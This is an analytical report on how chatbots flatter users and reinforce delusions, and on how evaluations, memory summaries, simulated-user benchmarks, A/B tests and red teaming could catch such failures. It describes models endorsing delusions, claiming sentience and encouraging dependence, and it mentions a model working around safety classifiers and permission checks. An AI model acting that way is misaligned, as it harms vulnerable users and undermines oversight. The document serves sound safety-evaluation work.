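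Microsoft had met a similar problem two and a half years earlier, in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in a long session with a journalist. The company acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone and temporarily limited their length. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026, JMIR Mental Health) cites the episode as an early sign that risk can emerge late in a conversation. Large developers should have been aware of this possibility by 2025.

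OpenAI first responded within days, when *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This helps only if the system detects that a conversation is sensitive, and Marta's messages would probably not have looked sensitive.

In October OpenAI reported results from a new set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable, while the August version of GPT-5 had become less safe as conversations lengthened. This was an improvement on a fault the company had admitted two months earlier. However, the results it showed in detail came from conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Those tests still check for forbidden content, but over more messages.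 A model could refuse every such request and still keep agreeing that the neighbours are spying on the user.

Longer conversations do not make every model less safe. In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as the delusional history grew, apparently because the history gave them more evidence that the user was unwell. Grok 4.1 Fast was the riskiest model even with no history. A short test can therefore overstate one model's safety and understate another's. The experiment used a single fictional user and mostly one reply per question, so it does not give reliable rankings, but the difference between the safer and riskier models was large.

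### What memory carries forward

Starting a new chat should break the loop, since the new chat doesn't include the model's earlier replies. Memory features weaken that protection by carrying details from one chat into the next. OpenAI had already suspected that memory contributed to the April update's flattery.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how several models gave personal advice with and without a memory profile of the student. With the profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so a company can apparently offer memory without making its chatbot more agreeable.

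One reason may be what memory systems keep. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial systems that extract short notes from old conversations. The notes tended to keep the user's mistaken belief and omit the correction that followed. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 could answer correctly by itself, it switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% when it had only notes from a system called Mem0.

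When the user in the earlier conversation admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 was only 6.9%. That offers little reassurance about people whose delusions persist after correction. The researchers used invented conversations about ordinary misconceptions, and chatbot companies may build memory differently, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Gemini is unknown.

A chatbot's ordinary memory may carry a user's beliefs into later chats without the warning signs. A person might describe suicidal thoughts on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask a question about medicines that seems harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries" for this situation. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they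 are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise its replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a summary and how long to take it into account.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. Within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

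The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and a model that responds safely only 60% of the time is still dangerous. The lower accuracy score also matters, because errors in a summary can affect later conversations just as correct warnings can. Above all, the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. Marta expresses no wish to hurt herself or anyone else, so nothing she wrote would clearly call for a summary.

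### Scoring the whole conversation

Morrin and his co-authors argue that safety tests should score how a conversation develops instead of scoring its last message. An evaluator would record when the first warning sign appears, whether the chatbot challenges or confirms it, how certain the user sounds in each message, and whether the chatbot keeps trying to help. Examiners already judge trainee doctors this way, by watching them complete a whole interview with an actor playing a patient.

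Many multi-turn tests stop after five turns, which is far shorter than the spirals clinicians hear about. Adam Raine exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Morrin and his co-authors accept that short tests are practical, but want researchers to check them regularly against long, realistic conversations.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single score can hide large changes in a model's replies over a long conversation. The researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month in which an isolated, sleepless man slides towards psychosis. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, so a test that ended that day would have given both credit. Claude Opus 4.1 did not treat the man's experiences as possible signs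 of illness until day 21, when its replies changed abruptly. A score based only on its final replies would have missed this earlier failure.

GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the man as unwell from day 21, but it never advised him to step back from the chatbot. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised his illness during the 30 days. The raters judged that these four became more emotionally supportive as he deteriorated, although the raters often disagreed about how to score support. The man's script stayed the same whatever the chatbot replied, so the experiment cannot show whether challenging him earlier would have helped.

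The earliest intervention does not always deserve the best score. On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended that the man stop talking to it. Sterna and colleagues class this as a separate kind of failure because it treated him as ill too soon. Morrin and his co-authors also object to abrupt refusals, which they compare to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. Research links sudden endings with worse outcomes in psychotherapy and on crisis lines, but nobody has yet shown the same for chatbots. A company that scores trajectories must therefore decide what counts as a good one with little evidence.

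Even someone who understood the transcript perfectly could not be sure how much danger a person is in. Two people can write nearly identical messages while one is calm and curious and the other is agitated and unable to consider that he might be wrong. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients sometimes say the least, while others who sound completely detached from reality may be no danger to anyone. Morrin and his co-authors therefore want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then to find out how they slept. They also propose that patients donate their chat logs and let researchers link them to health records, with strict privacy protections.

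Such research would be slow and intrusive, and companies can score trajectories without waiting for it. But it would combine the messages, which the company has, with information the company lacks, such as whether the user slept that night or stopped seeing his friends. His family may know these things, but they often don't read the messages until after the crisis.

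## Tests that would have caught the failures

Since August 2025 researchers have published tests that score how chatbots treat deluded, suicidal or dependent users, and GPT-4o does badly on most of them. Running one of these tests would have been enough to prevent the failures if OpenAI could have built it at the time, if it separates harmful models from safer ones, and if a bad score would have stopped the release. The second condition matters because a test that every model passes or every model fails gives no reason to hold back a particular release.

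OpenAI also had two faults to catch, and a test could easily have caught one and missed the other. The April update, HH, flattered people in single replies. GG, the version OpenAI went back to, harmed people who were losing touch with reality, and did so in long conversations.

### What companies could test before 2025

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, ran a simple test of this kind in 2020, five years before the April update. ChatGPT did not exist yet, but outside developers, including Replika, could already build on the company's language model. Krueger was alarmed that people in poor mental health trusted it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that she asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and that it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told them that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

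Krueger needed little more than access to the model, so OpenAI could have repeated her tests on every later one. She was testing for dangerous content, though, and OpenAI later trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and tested their answers about suicide. One of those models, HH, passed those tests. Krueger also worried that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and a list of questions cannot measure that risk. Her findings also did not lead to a test that could block a model. OpenAI employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether Replika should have access, and some thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

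By 2022, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy, after a researcher warned in 2021 about "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above everything else. In the test, an invented user describes himself, for example as a conservative or a liberal, and asks a multiple-choice question on which those groups disagree. The score is the share of the model's answers that match the user's presumed opinion.

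Any large developer could have copied this test, which shows whether a new version echoes people's opinions more than the old one. It might not have caught HH, because a model can praise a terrible business plan and encourage a furious user while its multiple-choice answers stay the same. It was even less likely to catch GG, because the invented users are not in distress and ask only one question each. But it did prove that a company could measure sycophancy. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when it launched HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and afterwards it mainly concluded that it had to speed up the work. By August it had scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore only a few months of work away from a test for the flattery when it launched HH, but had not made that work urgent.

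A test for delusions would have been harder to build, but the idea was already available. Sterna and colleagues trace the term "AI psychosis" to Østergaard, who described in 2023 how a chatbot might become a central part of someone's delusions. Testing long conversations cheaply also takes one language model that can play the user and another that can grade the replies. *DelusionEval* lists an early example called EmoAgent, which put simulated users with psychological problems into conversation with chatbots. Outside researchers published it in April 2025, the month of OpenAI's update, so OpenAI could have built a similar test by then.

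### One delusional conversation, five models

Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher play the user, so their method didn't need a simulated one. In September 2025 the researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant on the ordinary ChatGPT site. Lee came to believe that he was living in a simulation and could edit reality. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of the evidence.

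The researchers then gave five models none, part or all of this conversation, followed by one of 16 test messages. For example, Lee asks whether he should hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist, or talks about suicide as if it were a graduation. People with psychology training scored 195 replies without knowing which model had written them. They rated four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and four protective ones, such as offering another explanation or directing Lee to help. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 3.

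| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The models' scores fall into two groups with a wide gap between them. Only one person rated most replies, but when several people scored the same reply they agreed well, so rating errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

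The choice of test message still matters. When Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication, every model, including GPT-4o, advised him to consult his prescriber. But GPT-4o also accepted that mood stabilisers dulled his perception of the simulation, and suggested logging what he perceived without them. A company that tested only messages about stopping medication, and checked only whether the model referred the user to a doctor, would have passed GPT-4o along with the safest models.

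OpenAI could have run such an experiment before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The model could process 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and Lee's conversation has about 30,000. Writing the script would have been the difficult part. Nicholls and colleagues drew on published cases of chatbot-related delusions and on psychiatrists who had treated such patients, but few cases were known in 2024. A psychiatrist could probably still have written a usable script, since patients had delusions about simulations and secret missions long before chatbots existed.

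The researchers tested the original GPT-4o, so their result suggests that the weakness existed a year before the April update. Reports of delusions remained rare during that year. A manager who saw a bad score in 2024 could have looked for harmed users, found almost none, and decided that the test was too sensitive.

### Simulated users

In Lee's conversation, each model has to continue from replies that GPT-5 wrote. With a simulated user, the tested model writes its own replies, so any failure develops from what it said itself. In Spiral-Bench, the August 2025 test on which GPT-5 came first, the language model Kimi K2 plays a curious, overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. The test consists of 30 such conversations, according to The Decoder. A grading model rates the intensity of each risky or protective behaviour from 1 to 3, and a weighted average gives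 a safety score from 0 to 100.

DeepSeek-R1-0528, which told the seeker to prick a finger and smear a drop of blood on a tuning fork, scored 22.4 points, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 both scored more than 86. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the same month as HH, so it could have learned from a test like this that it already had a model that resisted delusions better than its default model.

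Spiral-Bench would also have given false reassurance about GPT-5. In September, a month after GPT-5 topped the ranking, GPT-5 Instant became Anima and helped build Lee's delusion. OpenAI's main chat model from August did badly on a delusion test the company built later. Paech may have tested a different version of GPT-5 from the one in ChatGPT, but someone deciding whether to launch the model could have made the same mistake.

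Another researcher, Tim Hua, got a different result by changing the simulated user. Claude 4 Sonnet had done poorly on Spiral-Bench, but it did well with the characters he wrote for *AI Induced Psychosis*, also from August 2025. Perhaps the excitement of Spiral-Bench's seeker looked like play, while Hua's characters were more obviously ill. If a company had used only one of these tests, its conclusion about the model could have depended on which one it picked.

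Every simulated user is based on assumptions about how ill people talk. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios. The simulated user begins to voice delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6, and in turns 7 to 9 the beliefs harden and the user withdraws from other people. Some real cases may develop this way, over weeks and with interruptions, but passing the test shows only that a model can handle the pattern the test assumes.

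To depend less on any one simulated user, Weilnhammer and colleagues created SIM-VAIL (published in February 2026), which has 30. Each combines one of five psychological vulnerabilities with one of six things a user may want, such as agreement with a belief, help with a risky plan or someone to depend on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. It tried to draw out harmful replies but was instructed not to ask directly for help with self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation ended when Claude judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns.

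Another Claude model graded the conversations from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, and newer versions generally improved on older ones, except at xAI, which makes Grok.

A Claude model won a test in which Claude models played the users and did the grading. To check for favouritism, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02, which they took as proof that the result was sound. But the 3.02 came from the Claude audit, and changing the auditor had almost doubled Claude's score, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Claude is the safest of the nine models, though it may well be.

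They also compared the automated grader with 27 clinicians, who rated 488 exchanges. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the grader's was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Between two clinicians it was 0.41. So the grader was about as reliable as a second clinician, but clinicians often disagreed about which replies were worrying. The clinicians marked only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial. Microsoft's AI division paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs one of the lead researchers. Its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine chatbots tested.

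One of their experiments addresses whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply, which the study of real chat logs by Mehta and his co-authors had left open. In 482 conversations, the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply with a calmer one and let the same chatbot carry on. Over the next five turns, its replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than without the change. The improvement lasted but was small, so correcting one reply is not enough to correct the conversation.

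SIM-VAIL separates models better than Spiral-Bench does, because it shows which kinds of user each model fails. For GG, SIM-VAIL's ten-turn conversations are a weakness. Scores rose as the conversations went on, and the test would miss a fault that appears only after a hundred turns.

### Transcripts from people who came to harm

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, uses messages from real users, so nobody has to guess how ill people talk. It contains 589 conversation histories, averaging about 19 messages, selected from the logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The tested model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes its own reply, which GPT-5.1 scores for a particular behaviour. The original chatbot's reply then replaces the tested model's before the next user message, so every model is tested on the same history.

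The table shows how often some of the tested models engaged in three of the 16 behaviors the test measures. The last row gives the scores of the chatbots that the 18 people had used.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
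| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

The first two rows matter most for what OpenAI could have noticed. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo and presented itself as sentient two and a half times as often. If OpenAI had compared the two models, it would have seen a clear deterioration before GG and HH existed. It would have had to examine each behaviour separately, because GPT-4o was better at discouraging self-harm and a combined score might have hidden the change. The problem is more extreme with the small Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B, which endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%.

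Cost would not have been an obstacle. Running GPT-4o through the whole test and grading its replies cost about $100.

OpenAI could not have built this test at the time, at least in this form. The test consists of conversations in which users were harmed, so outsiders could not have made it before the harm happened. OpenAI had its users' conversations but was not searching them for distress. Its best opportunity came in March 2025, when enthralled users wrote to Sam Altman. The company could have asked some of them for permission to read their chats and turned those chats into a test within weeks. That might have been in time for the decision to go back to GG.

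In the test, GPT-4o behaved much better than the original chatbots had, although most of the selected conversations came from some version of GPT-4o. Part of the difference arises because the researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The rest may arise because people used ChatGPT with its memory and standing instructions, and perhaps a worse version of the model, while researchers usually use the model without those features, through the developer interface.

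That difference can change a result. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Paech and their co-authors ran 56 conversations of 20 turns and compared ChatGPT's chat interface with its developer interface. The two gave different results, and when the researchers retested one model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. OpenAI can test the product exactly as users get it, so it could have measured these differences better than any outsider.

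Automated graders make mistakes here too. In an earlier check, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human raters on 79.8% of items. A grader that is wrong about one time in five can still rank models correctly. Suppose it misses 20% of bad replies and flags 20% of good ones as bad. A model that gives bad replies half the time then scores 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. For a model that gives bad replies 10% of the time, the grader flags 8 of the 10 bad replies in every 100 and 18 of the 90 good ones, for a score of 26%. The measured gap is 24 points instead of 40, but the models stay in the same order.

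This works only if the grader errs equally often with every model. GPT-5.1 might grade GPT-5.4 more leniently, because both come from OpenAI and may write in a similar style. But it wasn't lenient with GPT-4o, so a bias toward OpenAI's models can't explain the whole table. The researchers also received funding from OpenAI and Google.

### GPT-4o's successors and the models of late 2026

In all these tests, GPT-4o was more dangerous to a delusional user than the OpenAI models that followed it. The tests used different users, graders and scales, so their shared finding is more convincing than any single score. The later models still have faults, but less dramatic ones. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less and referred people to outside help more appropriately, but was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Nina Vasan of Stanford, whose laboratory compared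 the two models with Common Sense Media in October 2025, praised the specific advice GPT-5 gave. But she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

*DelusionEval* has no scores for models released after the first half of 2026. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers later ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. It tests 809 good and bad behaviours in three situations each, and runs every situation once with a simulated adult and once with a simulated teenager. Across ten models, this makes 48,540 conversations. On psychological matters, the models showed the desired behaviour in 68.8% of tests but avoided the harmful one in only 44.6%.

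Those figures come from stress tests, so they do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. In emotional conversations, the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of tests, and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%. With simulated teenagers, they were 20 percentage points less likely than with adults to give emotional support without fostering dependence.

OpenAI's testers disliked HH partly because it was too eager to keep the conversation going. If nearly every model now does this, a test for it cannot distinguish a harmful release from a normal one, and a company that compared its new model with its competitors' would conclude that nothing was wrong. The company would have to decide for itself what is acceptable, but on some behaviours the experts MIT Media Lab consulted agreed only a little better than chance.

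### Choosing the right test without hindsight

In early 2025, without the hindsight of late 2026, OpenAI's staff would have had to choose what to test for from a long list of possible harms. Testing for all of them could produce too many false alarms. If each of ImpactBench's 809 measures had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update would fail about 40 of them, and managers who saw that many failures at every launch would soon stop reading them.

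OpenAI could have put sycophancy on a short list of risks to test in April 2025 without hindsight, because its staff were already discussing it. Suicide was already on the list. Delusions were harder to foresee. The company had Østergaard's warning, the Bing episode of 2023 and the strange emails of March 2025, none of which proved that people were falling ill. It would be unfair to call OpenAI negligent for not having a delusion test in May 2024, but the case for one was much stronger by late April 2025, when the company chose to go back to GG.

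Engineers may train models to pass the tests their company has chosen, which Weilnhammer and colleagues give as a reason to distrust fixed sets of questions. Nicholls and colleagues saw possible traces of such training in GPT-5.2, which answered three versions of a question about its consciousness with much the same metaphor about tuning an instrument. Such training is welcome if the improvement carries over to situations the engineers did not foresee, as it sometimes does. When Lee asked GPT-5.2 for a letter telling his family about the simulation, it refused and instead drafted one in which he says he is frightened and needs help.

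GPT-5.4 appeared five months before *DelusionEval*, so its good result can't come from training on that test, but later models' results might. *DelusionEval* shares its anonymised conversations only with people who sign an agreement, while ImpactBench publishes its scenarios and transcripts. Publishing them lets outsiders check the scores, but it also lets developers train their models on the test. A company can avoid this problem in its own tests by renewing them from recent production data, as deployment simulation does.

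### Whether a bad score would have stopped a release

No test can meet this condition by itself, because meeting it depends on the people who read the score. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. In April 2025 the company overrode its testers, partly because they had only impressions while the metrics looked good. A bad sycophancy score would have given the testers a number too, for a behaviour that the company's own rules discouraged. With that score, it seems more likely than not that OpenAI would have delayed HH, which it withdrew within days once users complained.

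It is more doubtful that a test would have stopped OpenAI from keeping GG. The company knew that GG was sycophantic and kept it for its technical gains. A poor result with simulated delusional users would have made that choice harder to defend, but dropping GG would have given hundreds of millions of people a visibly weaker product to avoid a risk that the company had not yet measured. A bad score also doesn't always prevent a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to launch GPT-5.6 Sol despite a significant decline in its self-harm score.

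Other companies' conduct suggests that the existence of a test changes little. By November 2025 the press had covered chatbot delusions for months, and both Spiral-Bench and *The Psychogenic Machine* were public. That month Google released Gemini 3 Pro and xAI released Grok 4.1 Fast, the two models with the highest risk scores in an experiment Nicholls and colleagues ran a few weeks later. Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro concentrated on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released later that month, did include a measure of how far the model encouraged delusions.

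Google and xAI both had the means to find these failures. Gemini 3 Pro could even identify its own. In one run, it told Lee that his psychiatrist did not have the "decryption key" to his awakening. In a separate run, after the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked for an assessment, it replied that it had "participated in, reinforced, and systematized the delusions."

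## The arithmetic of rare failures and the limits of red teaming

A bad score can stop a release only if the model fails at least once during the test. A rare failure may not occur in the test at all, but we can use basic probability to calculate how large the test must be to have a good chance of catching it.

### How a clean result can mislead

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, and testers run *n* conversations that resemble ordinary use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the failure occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, testers who run 3,000 conversations have a 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%, chance of seeing none. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 had one conversation a week, a failure this rare would happen about 80,000 times a week.

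To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the testers need enough conversations to bring (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 conversations.

By the same rule, if *n* conversations all go well, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that many published safety tests contain fewer than a few hundred prompts. A model that answers 300 prompts safely could still fail 1 time in 100. Some tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra obeyed restrictions found no failures, but in September 2026 OpenAI added a warning to the model's system card that this did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

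Companies do encounter failures this rare. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company monitored its own use and caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or 1 in 10,000. That behaviour has nothing to do with vulnerable users, but it shows that a company can find such rare failures by monitoring a very large amount of real use.

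### Choosing whom to test

For a failure that affects only vulnerable users, *p* is the share of conversations with such users multiplied by the failure rate in those conversations. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations with Claude. If we assume that a model fails in 3% of those conversations, *p* is 1/300 × 0.03, or 1 in 10,000 again.

A random sample of 3,000 conversations would then include about ten with vulnerable users. The chance that the model handles all ten well is 0.97^10, or 74%, the same as before, because the other 2,990 conversations add no information about this failure. If the testers instead pose realistically as vulnerable users in every conversation, the failure rate in their test is 3%, and they need about 100 conversations rather than 30,000.

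For GPT-4o the test could have been smaller still. In *DelusionEval*, the November 2024 version endorsed a delusion in 36.7% of its replies. At that rate, seven replies give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The researchers had chosen passages in which an earlier chatbot behaved badly, so seven is too optimistic. But even at a tenth of that rate, OpenAI would have had the same chance of finding the fault with about 80 replies, provided the test included deluded users.

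All of this depends on how realistic the simulated users are, though testing can still work if they are somewhat unrealistic. If they set off the failure in 1% of conversations instead of 3%, testers need 300 conversations instead of 100. The advantage over random sampling disappears only if simulated users set off the failure 300 times less often than real users do. But if simulated users never do what sets off the failure, no number of conversations will reveal it.

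The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. Suppose instead that the model almost always fails one kind of vulnerable user in 33 and never fails the rest, which still averages to 3%. A hundred conversations with one simulated user would miss the failure 97% of the time. In SIM-VAIL, each chatbot talked to 30 simulated users three times, for 90 conversations. If failures were independent across conversations, 90 conversations would miss a 3% failure only 6% of the time. If failures depended entirely on the type of user, the test would be equivalent to 30 conversations and would miss it 40% of the time. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that repeats with the same user and chatbot gave similar scores, so adding new kinds of user is probably more useful than repeating old ones.

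Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to GPT-5.1, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated six of the questions as the most dangerous. The model answered one of those six directly in 81 of 100 attempts and almost never answered the other five. A test that left out that one question would have found almost no failures, however often the testers repeated it.

A test can use realistic messages and still leave out a whole type of user. The clinicians who checked SIM-VAIL rated its exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average, and said that 44% read as genuine. But they judged individual exchanges, so their ratings don't show whether the testers chose the right users.

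Stamatis and colleagues compared test results with real use for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. Ash's failure rates on published tests about suicide and self-harm ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%. In 20,000 real conversations, they found three mentions of self-harm (0.015%) that did not lead to an offer of crisis help. They found no such lapse for suicide risk.

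Most of the gap arises because few of the real conversations involved suicide or self-harm. The three lapses were 0.38% of the conversations that a language model had flagged as possibly involving either, which implies that it flagged about 790 of the 20,000. The failure rates in the tests range from about the same as that 0.38% to 30 times higher. Some of the remaining difference arises because the tests left out Ash's separate safety classifier and scored different behaviour. The researchers conclude that companies should rely less on fixed tests and more on continuous checks of real use, a conclusion that also favours their own product.

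Even 20,000 real conversations leave a lot of uncertainty about the failure rate. Observing three failures is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, and observing none is consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 6,700. The true numbers of failures could also be higher because clinicians reviewed only conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had missed.

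### How many users show signs of distress

A company with production data can estimate the share of vulnerable users directly. OpenAI published such estimates in October 2025, along with the effect of that month's GPT-5 update. The table shows how common possible warning signs were and how much the update reduced replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines. The reductions in the hard tests are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

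| Signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Fewer bad replies in hard tests | Fewer bad replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 90% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 60% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 95% | about 80% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so their shares can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and passing thoughts. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods and users changed. Anyone who multiplies them by a later user count assumes that the shares have stayed the same.

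These figures are also estimates of how many people show signs of trouble, and don't measure how many got a harmful reply. OpenAI said that small differences in measurement can significantly change the result for such rare events, partly because a system that catches most real cases also raises false alarms. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites Steven Adler's caution that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

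The estimates make random sampling look even less practical. If a model failed 3% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, it would fail about 1 in 48,000 users overall. A random sample would need more than 140,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. A test made up only of users with these signs would still need about 100.

OpenAI's offline evaluations use this advantage by focusing on difficult cases. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October model followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. About 100 conversations per model would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

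A drawback of the hard tests is that their scores may not show how much the model has improved in ordinary use. For psychosis and mania, bad replies fell by about 90% in the hard tests but by 65% in real use. The hard tests also showed a larger improvement for emotional reliance. For suicide and self-harm, the two figures are nearly the same, although the real-use figure includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI had introduced.

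### Why an A/B test can miss a doubling

An A/B test has plenty of real users, which may help with realism. But showing that the new version fails more often than the old one takes many more conversations than finding a single failure.

Suppose the old version fails in 1 conversation in 10,000 and the new one in 2. Statisticians usually want a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of conversations with each version is

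*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives about 7.85 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.00000001, or 235,000 conversations with each version. By the end of such a test, the old version would have failed about 24 people and the new one about 47.

A smaller test can easily give the wrong result. With 10,000 conversations per version, the company should expect one failure with the old version and two with the new one. About 40% of the time, the new version would look as safe as the old one, or safer, by chance. A threefold increase, such as GPT-5.6 Sol showed in simulated self-harm conversations, is easier to detect, but detecting it still takes about 78,000 conversations per version.

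ChatGPT has far more traffic than these numbers require. But a person or program must label each conversation as a failure or not, and labelling errors raise the required number of conversations further. Without labels for harmful replies, the April 2025 trial of HH could have included a million people and still not shown whether HH harmed more of them.

The company also needs fewer labelled conversations if it compares only those with vulnerable users. If the failure rate among them rises from 3% to 6%, about 750 conversations per version are enough to detect the change. But if only 1 in 300 conversations involves a vulnerable user, the company would have to search about 225,000 per version to find those 750. It would also have to run the trial long enough for harm to develop, since a delusional spiral may take weeks.

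### What red teamers can and cannot supply

Red teamers avoid much of this arithmetic because they look for weaknesses in a chatbot's replies and press on them, rather than waiting for a failure to turn up. If a skilled tester can provoke a failure in one attempt out of five, 14 attempts give a 95% chance of finding it, however rare it is in ordinary use. In Nicholls and colleagues' study, a researcher playing Lee got GPT-5 Instant to help build a delusion in a single long conversation.

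A company that wants to find such failures has to ask its red teamers to look for them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, quoted by CyberScoop, reports more than 9,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers and experts. At four conversations an hour, that would be 36,000 conversations, slightly more than the 30,000 needed to be likely to find a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000. But the testers were not imitating ordinary users. OpenAI's priority topics included violent attack planning, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and biological weapons. GPT-5 failed OpenAI's later tests on delusions and emotional reliance.

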